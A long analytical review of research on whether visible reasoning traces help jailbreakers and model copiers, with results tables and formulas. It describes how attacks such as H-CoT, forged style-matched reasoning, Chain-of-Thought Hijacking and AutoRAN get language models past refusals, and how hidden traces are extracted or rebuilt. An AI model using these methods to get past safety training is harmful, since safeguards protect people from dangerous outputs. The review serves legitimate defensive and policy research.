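The paper's headline result is that H-CoT cut refusals from about 98% to below 2%. The second figure holds only "in some cases", and on average 5.4% of attempts on o1 failed. The replies were also detailed. A language model rated their harmfulness from 0 to 5, and o1's average rose from 0.04 to 4.30. An older attack that disguises the request as coded text succeeded against o1 in 32% of attempts, but its replies averaged only 0.50 for harmfulness.

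### Was the visible trace the cause?

Kuo and colleagues conclude that providers should avoid displaying safety reasoning. They praise OpenAI for masking the thoughts that the o3-mini website showed for some dangerous requests. But they didn't test whether an imitation written by somebody who had never seen o1's thoughts would work as well, and their advice depends on that comparison.

Their o3-mini result points the other way. In their table, H-CoT did better on o3-mini than on o1, in both success rate and harmfulness, although they write that it did somewhat worse and suggest that the lack of displayed thoughts could explain this. H-CoT raised the success rate slightly less on o3-mini (89.6 points, against 93.8 on o1) because o3-mini was easier to attack to begin with, and with success rates this close to 100% there was little room for a larger increase. Hiding o3-mini's thoughts did not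 appear to protect it while o1's thoughts were visible.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini also provide little evidence about whether visible reasoning helps an attacker. Each model had already given a harmful answer to 48 of the 50 requests at least once in five attempts. For those requests, the researchers reused the thoughts that had accompanied a successful answer, so the attacker already had the answer before using the trace, and H-CoT made the success repeatable. The researchers left the safety reasoning in, which they had not done with o1, and it did not trigger a refusal.

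H-CoT also works on models that don't reason. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran it on the same 50 requests through OpenAI's API in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*. The models refused every request without the attack, but it succeeded on 88% of them with GPT-3.5, 92% with GPT-4o and 96% with GPT-4.1. None of the three writes a trace before answering, so the attack can't have worked by skipping a written safety check. A simpler possibility is that a message full of detailed work on a subject leads a language model to produce more of it.

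Among reasoning models, the rerun succeeded on 80% of requests with o3-mini and 70% with o1, but only 40% with o4-mini and 16% with o3. The newer models resisted better even though OpenAI still showed summaries. They may have had better safety training, or the imitations of o1 may have matched their style poorly. Adding instructions in the part of the input reserved for developers raised the rate for o3 to as much as 38%.

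The best evidence that style matters comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The researchers had a language model write fake reasoning in the target model's style that concluded the request was allowed, and put it in the user's message. On 313 harmful requests, this raised the success rate from 0–4% to more than 80% for o4-mini and two gpt-oss models, and to 17–52% for three GPT-5 models. When they reworded the fake reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

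Obviously irrelevant reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). An attacker who can succeed with an irrelevant reason gains little from learning why the model really refused.

To find out why style has this effect, Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's hidden states. They placed identical passages of web text between different markers, so the classifier could learn only how the model represents the source of a text. They used it to estimate the probability that the model represented a given token as its own reasoning. The fake reasoning scored 79% on average, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%, and the reworded version scored 29%. Attempts with higher scores succeeded more often, from 9% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

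These forgeries contain false safety verdicts, the kind of text that failed on o1 in the H-CoT experiment. Differences between the models and their training may fully explain the different results. It may also matter that o1's displayed thoughts were summaries, so an edited copy would not have matched the style of its real trace.

If style is what matters, an attacker needs to have seen reasoning of the right kind, but it can come from a model other than the target. Ye and colleagues found the styles of several model families similar enough that one set of examples worked on most of the models they attacked. Anyone can read such examples in the output of open-weight models. Hiding its traces therefore gives a company little protection from this attack while others publish theirs.

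### Attacks that don't use the text of a trace

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works differently from H-CoT despite the similar name. It places the harmful request inside a long, harmless puzzle, so the model reasons for several minutes before reaching it. A second model refines the puzzle automatically, using the target's reply, whether it refused, and how long it reasoned. The method doesn't depend on the trace's content, and a provider that charges customers for the full length of a hidden trace still reveals that length.

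The researchers compared the two attacks on a fixed set of 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

| Model | H-CoT | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11% | 94% |

The size of the gap is uncertain, because the inventors of one attack ran both attacks, and because H-CoT's success depends heavily on how well someone adapts the imitated reasoning to each request. The right-hand column is more informative, because it shows that an attacker could get past four commercial models almost every time without imitating their reasoning or reading why they had refused.

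Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what they call refusal dilution. In the hidden states of Qwen3 14B they found a direction v associated with refusing, and measured how strongly the state h at the last token of the input pointed along it:

R = ⟨h, v⟩

Removing this direction raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%, so the direction helps cause refusals. As the puzzle reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, R fell for harmful requests in the later layers. In a related test with shorter traces, the model paid less attention to the harmful words as the trace grew.

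The length of the reasoning doesn't alone determine whether an attack succeeds. In an early experiment that fitted the theory well, another open model, s1-32B, complied with 27% of harmful requests when it did almost no reasoning, 51% with its natural amount and 80% when the prompt encouraged more. But when the researchers varied GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort under the full attack, the success rate was 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. Each of these tests used only 50 requests.

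### The experiment that would isolate visibility

To measure how much a visible trace helps an attacker, researchers would attack the same model with the same requests and the same number of attempts, and vary only whether the attacker can read the trace. The attacker should be free to find the best strategy in each condition, since a method designed around traces will do worse without them. Graders shouldn't know which condition a reply came from. A third condition, in which the attacker sees a summary of the trace, would show whether the summaries that most large American providers now display also help attackers.

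The withheld condition also depends on the text staying hidden, which isn't guaranteed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that contestants exposed hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each. Panfilov and colleagues recovered harmful text from a hidden trace even though the visible answer was benign.

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this experiment. It tests an automated attacker, also called AutoRAN, that uses a small open-weight model edited so that it doesn't refuse. Before seeing any output from the target, this model drafts a rough plan for the harmful task and uses it to write an innocently framed request. If the target refuses and displays its reasons, AutoRAN rewrites the request to answer them. If the target refuses without displaying reasons, AutoRAN tries a different framing. It stops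 after ten attempts.

AutoRAN often succeeded on its first attempt. It needed an average of 1.00 to 1.06 attempts to get past OpenAI's o3, so the model's displayed reasoning can have played almost no part. The reasoning mattered more with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where AutoRAN used the reasons for a refusal in 11% to 28% of its successes, depending on the model and the set of requests.

The researchers then reran the test on these two models, withholding all reasoning from the attacker. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the success rates.

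| Requests | o4-mini, reasoning shown | o4-mini, withheld | Claude 3.7, reasoning shown | Claude 3.7, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50) | 100% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| StrongReject (54) | 96.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| HarmBench (50) | 100% | 96% | 92% | 86% |

Each fall is only one to three requests, which could easily be chance, but all six go in the same direction. Combined, the figures correspond to 297 successes out of 308 with the reasoning shown and 285 with it withheld. In the notation of the first section, V is about 96.4 for this attack and H about 92.5, so hiding the reasoning prevents roughly 4 attacks in 100. The attacker also needed 5% to 15% more attempts per success when the reasoning was hidden. Latent reasoning would put the attacker in much the same position, unless it also changed how well the model refuses.

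This is a small effect for a paper whose abstract calls the transparency of reasoning "a critical and exploitable attack surface". The true effect may be larger, though. AutoRAN succeeds so often that the trace has little room to help, and a weaker attack might depend on it more. Its designers also developed their methods with reasoning in view, and the attack still had that knowledge built in when they withheld the target's text. The experiment also used only about 50 requests per set. By the usual formula, a study that gave different requests to each condition would need about 550 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 92%. Liang and colleagues used the same requests in both conditions, which reduces the number needed, but 50 is still very few.

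The term "success" is also generous, because AutoRAN tends to obtain structured outlines rather than finished products such as a complete persuasive article. A separate safety classifier judged between 66% and 96% of the successful replies from these two models to be unsafe.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether AutoRAN's imitations shift a model from safety checking to task work. They took the openings of two traces by Qwen3 8B, one written in response to a plain harmful request and the other under attack. On average, adding the attack made each token of the first opening about 5 times less likely and each token of the second about 17 times more likely. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model's text is usually more likely under the prompt that produced it than under another.

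Adding safety instructions was a simple defence that worked much better than hiding the reasoning. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet strict instructions that warned it about such framings, AutoRAN's success on AdvBench fell from 96% to 8%. One of the instructions was to keep ethical deliberation out of the trace, but withholding the whole trace had reduced success only to 92%, so the other instructions probably caused most of the drop. The instructions also raised Claude's refusal rate on harmless requests from 9.6% to 22.1% in a separate test.

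Training a model on examples of the attack can still leave it vulnerable to new framings. After such training, attacks on Qwen3 8B succeeded at most 10% of the time with familiar framings but between 86% and 92% of the time with new ones.

### How current models fare

All these success rates are for models from 2025 or earlier. Kuo and colleagues' paper was also their report to OpenAI from early safety testing of o3-mini, so the company has known about H-CoT from the start. Researchers still use the attack to test defences. In May 2026, for example, *Self-ReSET* used H-CoT prompts made from DeepSeek-R1's traces to test a safety-training method on two smaller open models.

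OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which should make published attacks less useful. In its tests with jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI credits new training techniques. It hides the raw traces of both models, so greater secrecy probably doesn't explain the improvement. The refusal rates don't isolate attacks that imitate reasoning, and they leave out the separate filters that OpenAI runs around its models.

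The 2025 rates still apply to copies of open-weight models that people downloaded then, because later safety training doesn't reach them.

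## Student-training experiments: what a rival gains from traces, summaries or answers alone

A rival trying to copy a model can use its traces more directly than an attacker writing jailbreaks can, by adding them to a student model's training data. To measure how much the traces help, researchers train identical students on different parts of a teacher model's output and compare their test scores.

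In one experiment, removing the reasoning cut a student's mathematics score by more than half, but in another, students did about as well without the exact traces. Much of this difference comes from what each team gave the students in place of a trace. Hiding traces seems to hinder a copier only slightly on short problems with checkable answers, and probably more on long tasks such as security work.

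### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Distillation originally meant training a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. A copier with an ordinary customer account gets only text, so the student learns to predict that text one token at a time. If the text consists of the tokens z_1 to z_n, the loss from the first section becomes a sum:

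loss = −Σ log p_student(z_i | x, z_1, …, z_(i−1))

Each token has its own term, so every intermediate step in a trace becomes a training target.

Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 again, and suppose that each number is one token and the other words don't matter. With invented probabilities, the student gets the first remainder (147) right half the time, the second (21) half the time once it has the first, and the final answer 90% of the time after that. The loss on the trace and answer is

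−ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 1.49

Nearly all of it comes from the two divisions, so training mostly makes the student better at division. That should also help with 1001 and 770, where the remainders are 231 and 77 and the answer is 77.

If the copier has only the answer, and the student gives 21 directly with probability 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91. This loss is larger but contains no information about which step the student can't do. The easiest way to reduce it is to make "21" more likely after this question, which doesn't help with 1001 and 770.

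Training on bare answers can also make a student worse, because a model that would have worked through a problem may learn to skip the working and guess. This complicates the experiments, since almost any training data looks good compared with data that damaged the student.

### Rebuilding traces from summaries and answers

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov designed their Trace Inversion method for a copier who can't see the target's traces. It has four steps:

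1. The copier collects traces from a surrogate, a reasoning model whose traces are readable. Another model condenses each trace into a summary that resembles the target's summaries.
2. The copier trains an inversion model to do the reverse, producing the surrogate's trace from the question, summary and answer. A separate version learns to work without the summary.
3. The copier sends new questions to the target and runs the inversion model on what comes back.
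4. The student trains on the questions, the invented traces and the target's answers.

The invented trace has to connect the question to the answer in steps that a student model can learn from, but it doesn't have to match the target's real reasoning. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 to query GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 times for this purpose.

They first used DeepSeek-R1 as the target, because its real traces are available for comparison. The surrogate was a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The inverted traces averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for the real ones, and shared many words with them. The students were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The table gives their percentage accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500), exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench), and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

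| Training data from R1 | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Traces inverted from answers | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
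| Traces inverted from summaries and answers | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 8.8 |
| Real traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

Students trained on real traces outscored those trained on answers alone in every column, by up to 22 points. Inversion with summaries recovered nearly all of that advantage for Qwen on MATH500 and about two thirds of it on JEEBench, but only 40% of it for Llama on MATH500. Without the summaries, students trained on inverted traces scored 5 to 8 points lower in mathematics and science, and Llama did hardly better than with answers alone.

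When the researchers trained the inversion model on R1's traces, students sometimes performed better when trained on the inverted traces than on the real ones. Qwen, for example, reached 74.4% on MATH500 with inverted traces. Real traces contain dead ends and reversals, whereas the inversion model starts from the answer and writes a cleaner solution. However, a rival copying a model with hidden traces would not have this training data.

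### The weak baselines behind the headline result

The best-known result comes from the attack on GPT-5.4 mini, which really does hide its traces. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on inverted traces and 16.4% after training on the model's summaries and answers. The gap is 36 points, but Llama had scored 42.1% before any training:

52.4 − 16.4 = (52.4 − 42.1) + (42.1 − 16.4) = 10.3 + 25.7

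Inverted traces therefore improved Llama by about 10 points. The other 26 points of the difference come from training on summaries and answers, which lowered its score. Training on the same data lowered Qwen's score from 28.3% to 1.6% on JEEBench and to zero on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that the students had stopped producing usable solutions.

A more useful comparison is with the result the copier could have achieved without GPT-5.4 mini. The inversion model used to get the 52.4% result learned from R1's traces, which anyone may use for training. The table compares training a student directly on a surrogate's traces with using those traces to invert GPT-5.4 mini's output.

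| Training data | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, inverted with help from R1 | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| Weak surrogate's traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, inverted with help from the weak surrogate | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |

With only the weak surrogate, attacking GPT-5.4 mini clearly helped in three of the four cases. With R1 available, it helped in only one, and Llama would have scored 7 points higher on MATH500 with R1's traces alone. That makes sense because R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these tests (both score around 91% on MATH500), so GPT-5.4 mini had little to add. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to be most useful when the target is much stronger than every model with readable traces. Providers worry most about this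 case, but this experiment doesn't test it.

The students were also poor copies. The weak surrogate, a free download a fraction of the students' size, scores 81.4% on MATH500. No student in the tables scores that high, and Qwen reached only 80.8% when the researchers increased the number of queries to 15,000. For mathematics, the copier would have done better to use the surrogate directly. The experiment shows that a student can learn from summaries, but not that a copier can reproduce a leading model this way.

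### Removing the worked solution altogether

A result in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) seems to favour hiding reasoning. Jiang trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 responses from a larger model, Qwen3 14B, covering mathematics, programming and general requests. The student scored 67.8% on MATH500 when the responses included their reasoning and 31.4% when Jiang removed it. Without the reasoning, its score on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, rose slightly from 91.5% to 93.9%.

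Jiang removed more than a provider normally hides. The teacher ran with its thinking mode off, so it worked through each problem in the response instead of in a separate trace. Removing that reasoning left only a result such as "42". A commercial reasoning model that hides its trace usually still explains its solution in the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same student scored 61.0% after training on R1's answers, a much smaller loss.

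Jiang scored the stripped responses as a user would receive them, and 12.6% were correct on the mathematics problems, compared with 78.4% of the whole responses. Deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't change whether its result is correct, so the stripping probably lost or garbled many results. If the training data had the same fault, the student was learning from mostly wrong answers, and missing reasoning explains only part of its fall in performance.

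The coding result is easier to explain. Jiang's method deletes the explanatory comments but leaves the function, which is itself a worked solution, so the student loses very little. A hidden trace could contain much more, such as designs the model considered and rejected before writing any code, but this experiment included nothing equivalent.

### What changes when the copier keeps training

Zhang and colleagues and Jiang both test the student as soon as distillation ends. In Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, the objection is that a capable copier wouldn't stop there. AI companies commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In its simplest form, the update to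 the student's parameters follows

average of r · ∇ log p_student(attempt)

where r is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the attempt more likely. If every attempt fails, every r is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

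1 − (1 − p)^k

A student that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, while a student with no chance on any single attempt will never solve it. Distillation therefore only needs to get the student from never solving a problem to solving it occasionally, after which reinforcement learning can make it reliable. An approximate trace may be enough for that first step.

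Distillation and reinforcement learning also have different effects. Distillation heavily penalizes the student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student learns to give some probability to every approach in the teacher's traces, including ones it can't yet carry out properly. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on approaches that already work. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning alone gave better accuracy than distillation alone in seven of eight models, but distillation did more to widen the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning was best in all five models where they tried it. It beat reinforcement learning alone by about 1 point or less for three Qwen models, and by 6 to 7 points for a Llama and a Gemma model.

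To test the value of exact traces, the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student and an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. Another model condensed the teacher's traces into summaries that kept the key results but not the full derivations. A small Llama model then expanded the summaries into approximate traces. This step needed only a prompt, whereas Trace Inversion requires a specially trained model.

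The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. Minerva and MATH500 are harder and draw on the same collection of competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| Expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
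| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 30.5 |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 26.7 |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 32.3 |
| Expanded summaries, after a second round of both | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that the gap essentially disappears after reinforcement learning. They base this on the two harder tests because, they argue, a copier cares most about difficult problems. On those tests, students trained on full traces scored an average of 2.7 points higher after distillation and 0.3 points lower after reinforcement learning.

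The full table is less clear-cut. On GSM8K, the student trained on full traces was still 12 points ahead after reinforcement learning, and the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than one that had skipped distillation. Averaged over all three tests, the gap shrank only from 4.9 points to 3.8. A second round with harder training problems repaired the loss on GSM8K but gave full traces a new 2.2-point lead on the harder tests. The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect a real difference between the two kinds of data. I therefore think the results fit a gap of a few points better than no gap, which would overstate how well the copier does.

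Two control experiments support the claim that summaries carry useful information, and show that the copier also needs to expand them. When the expander wrote traces without seeing any summaries, the student gained nothing over reinforcement learning alone. When the student trained on unexpanded summaries, its early gains disappeared after reinforcement learning.

The researchers then repeated the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries these models show customers. They had also extracted the hidden traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini, so they could compare the two. After reinforcement learning, expanded summaries again worked about as well as the real traces.

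This test is not very sensitive, however. Students trained on real traces averaged 29.1% with Claude as the teacher and 28.8% with GPT-5 mini, while the student of the free Qwen teacher averaged 30.5%. If a student learns no more from Claude than from a small open model, the experiment can't detect any extra ability that Claude's exact traces might transfer. The problems were also easy for Claude, whose median trace was only 175 tokens long, so a summary had little to leave out. R1's traces in Zhang and colleagues' study were about 35 times as long on average.

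The finding also depends on a single student model. Qwen students scored the same whether they trained on full traces, expanded summaries or neither, and two other small models were too weak for the method to work. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics.

### OpenAI's test of exact traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, takes the opposite position and argues that protecting exact traces is important for cybersecurity. The company trained students on coding and defensive security tasks. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, students with exact traces outperformed those with high-level summaries after distillation and a light round of reinforcement learning. O'Shei gives no scores,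 so the advantage could be small or very large.

The two findings may not conflict. Javaheri and colleagues also found that full traces beat unexpanded summaries. O'Shei doesn't mention any expansion in OpenAI's experiment. If there was none, OpenAI compared exact traces with a weaker attack than the one that nearly closed the gap in mathematics.

The tasks could also explain a difference. A mathematical trace is largely a chain of results, which a summary can list. Someone investigating a security fault has to decide which file to read next, test explanations that turn out to be wrong, and recognize when to abandon one. A high-level summary can report the outcome and omit most of those decisions. Reinforcement learning is also harder here than in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, because each attempt takes longer and success may be difficult to check. A light round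 of it would therefore leave more of the original gap.

A larger student could benefit either more or less from seeing full traces. It can probably learn more from the detail in a long trace, but it can also fill in more of the missing steps by itself when it sees only a summary or an answer.

OpenAI has an interest in its result, which supports a policy that also protects its business. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also calls traces a prime target for copiers, but the Forum is an industry body whose members share that interest. Javaheri and colleagues set out to show that existing defences fail, and using small students with short traces made it easier to find no difference. But they released most of their code, and Panfilov helped invent the extraction attack whose value their result reduces. Copiers' behaviour also provides some evidence, since the operators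 in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* made the effort to extract hidden reasoning and so presumably expected it to be worth more than the summaries.

### How much hiding slows a copier, task by task

For mathematics and similar problems with checkable answers, hiding the trace behind a summary probably delays a copier only briefly. The copier has to pay for an expander, which costs little compared with reinforcement learning, and may lose a few points of accuracy. Withholding the summary as well would slow the copier more, judging by the 5 to 8 points that Trace Inversion lost without it. Reinforcement learning might recover some of that loss, but none of these studies tried it with the summary withheld.

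For short programs, hiding the trace seems to offer no protection, and training on traces can even lower the student's score. When Zhang and colleagues removed the invented reasoning from their coding examples and kept only the answers, Llama's score on HumanEval+ rose from 20.7% to 51.2%. Results on harder programming problems were mixed. Qwen scored 8 points higher when trained on R1's real traces than on its answers alone, while Llama scored about the same with either.

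Traces seem to help a student more on tasks that take many steps. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% when it didn't. Cutting each block of reasoning short was worse than removing it. The student completed 31.0% of tasks with blocks cut to 500 characters and 26.8% with blocks cut to 250, perhaps because it learned to stop mid-thought.

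The same researchers may have accidentally tested the effect of hiding reasoning. When they gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning didn't get longer, and the student's score fell 17 points to 24.4%. They suspect that the teacher was doing more of its reasoning out of sight and writing something closer to a summary. If so, the student did worse because it couldn't copy the useful reasoning. But the student was trained without an expander or reinforcement learning, so a rival that used them might lose less.

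For security work, the evidence is OpenAI's result, which favours hiding by an unknown amount.

In all these areas, hiding traces protects only what a copier can't learn from a model with readable traces. The AI researcher Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough that Claude or GPT are no longer needed as teachers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from leading models are an efficient way to start a student's reasoning training but far from the main reason for Chinese companies' progress, and that losing access wouldn't slow those companies much. These are informed opinions and not measurements, but they fit the Trace Inversion results, in which R1's free traces were usually at least as useful as anything the copier could rebuild from GPT-5.4 mini.

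## Defences that alter the trace instead of hiding it

Hiding a trace also keeps it from honest customers, including those who want to check an answer or debug their software. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to show a trace that a person can follow but that is of little use for training a student model, an approach they call antidistillation.

The published methods work well against a copier who trains on the unaltered text, but much less well against one who cleans or selects it first. Many of them also spoil the trace for human readers. The methods probably do little to stop the trace from revealing private data or dangerous details.

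### Antidistillation sampling

A teacher model can usually continue a trace in several ways that work about equally well for it, but some of them teach a student model more than others. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) makes the teacher less likely to choose the more instructive ones.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of worked problems. Training the proxy on a single token, with a small step size η, changes that loss by about

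η · ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p_proxy(token; θ)⟩

If this is positive, the token would make the proxy worse at the problems. Working it out separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, but there is a shortcut. The provider computes g = ∇ℓ(θ) once and makes two copies of the proxy. It shifts one slightly along g, which makes it worse at the problems, and the other slightly the opposite way, which makes it better. Comparing the two copies gives an estimate for all tokens at once:

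Δ(token) = [log p_proxy(token; θ + εg) − log p_proxy(token; θ − εg)] / 2ε

Here ε is the size of the shift. The teacher then draws its next token from

p(token) = (1/Z) · exp[log p_teacher(token)/τ + λ·Δ(token)]

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With λ = 0, the teacher samples normally.

Suppose the teacher has just written "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147" and is choosing its next word. With invented numbers, and with τ = 1, λ = 1 and ε = 0.01:

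| Next word | Teacher | Worse proxy | Better proxy | Δ | Teacher with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Next" | 60% | 49.5% | 50.5% | −1 | 28% |
| "So" | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 38% |
| "Hmm" | 10% | 5.05% | 4.95% | +1 | 34% |

The better proxy favours "Next", so the defence makes that word less likely. "Hmm" becomes more than three times as likely.

The number 147 is much harder to shift. If the teacher gives it a probability of 99.9% and a wrong number 0.1%, the same values of Δ (−1 for the right number and +1 for the wrong one) reduce it only to 99.3%. The wording of a trace can therefore change a lot while most of the arithmetic stays correct. But small risks of error add up over a long trace, and the teacher makes more mistakes as λ increases.

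Savani and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. On grade-school word problems (GSM8K), when the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89%, the student's fell from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell by the same amount did not harm the student. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, the student's accuracy fell from 52% to 40% when the teacher's fell by 4%. The student did learn the altered traces, since its loss on them fell during training, but its loss on held-out traces rose.

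This defence requires both copies of the proxy to run for every token, which Savani and colleagues estimated roughly doubles the provider's computation. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which generation took about three and a half times as long as without the defence and needed nearly twice the peak memory.

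### Rewriting the finished trace, or retraining the last layer

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher finish its trace normally, then have a second model rewrite the steps. Another language model searches for the best rewriting instruction by proposing candidates and improving them based on how much each one harms a set of proxy students.

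Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems), a reduction of up to 61%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A leading provider is unlikely to see the same gain. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was far larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher, and a company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct its mistakes.

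Rewriting can also add a watermark, which helps a provider recognise a copy later. Ma and colleagues planted an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target in 10% of the traces. A student trained on the traces learns the association, so the provider can check a suspected copy by sending it the trigger. Five queries were enough to identify an 8-billion-parameter student every time, with no false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the detection rate was 55% after five queries and 99% after twenty. The watermark survived filtering and paraphrasing, but it provides evidence only after the copying has happened, and the provider needs access to the suspected model.

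Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, instead fine-tune the teacher's final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. In effect, the training minimises

loss on correct text − λ · (difference from the proxy students' predictions)

and counts the second term only for tokens in the trace, so that the answer stays accurate. The defended version of the same 7-billion-parameter teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on a science exam. One small student, Gemma 3 1B, lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 39 on a test of common sense.

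The baseline for those students' losses is unclear. Li and colleagues describe the comparison model in one place as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as a student with no distillation. If it was the former, part of the loss is just the benefit that the copier failed to get, but if it was the latter, the traces made the student worse than it would have been without distillation. The results are also sensitive to λ, since raising it to about three times its default value reduced both the teacher's and the student's scores to near zero.

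Antidistillation sampling and DOGe alter the text that the teacher uses to compute its answer, so a strong setting can ruin the answer, and the provider can monitor only the altered reasoning. A rewriter works on a copy of the trace, so the provider keeps the original for monitoring but has to run another model, and the user has to wait for it. DOGe has one advantage for open-weight models, because a developer can publish the altered layer with the rest of the weights. However, anyone who downloads them can retrain that layer.

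### What happens when the copier looks at the data

Many of the altered traces look strange. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) shows traces from antidistillation sampling that lapse into broken grammar and loops of repeated words, and DOGe traces that change the subject abruptly. On average, the antidistillation traces each contained about 600 repeated tokens, and 59% of their text had no meaningful content. Li and colleagues, who developed DOGe, show a failure they call rare, in which it produced meaningless text in mixed languages before the correct answer.

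The 59% figure may be unusually bad. In Hartman and colleagues' version of antidistillation sampling, the teacher solved only 27% of GSM8K problems with λ at 0.11. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same teacher, with the same proxy, solved at least 70% at almost the same setting. But it also reports that the traces often contained repetitive passages that were easy to spot, and that removing these before training recovered much of the student's lost accuracy.

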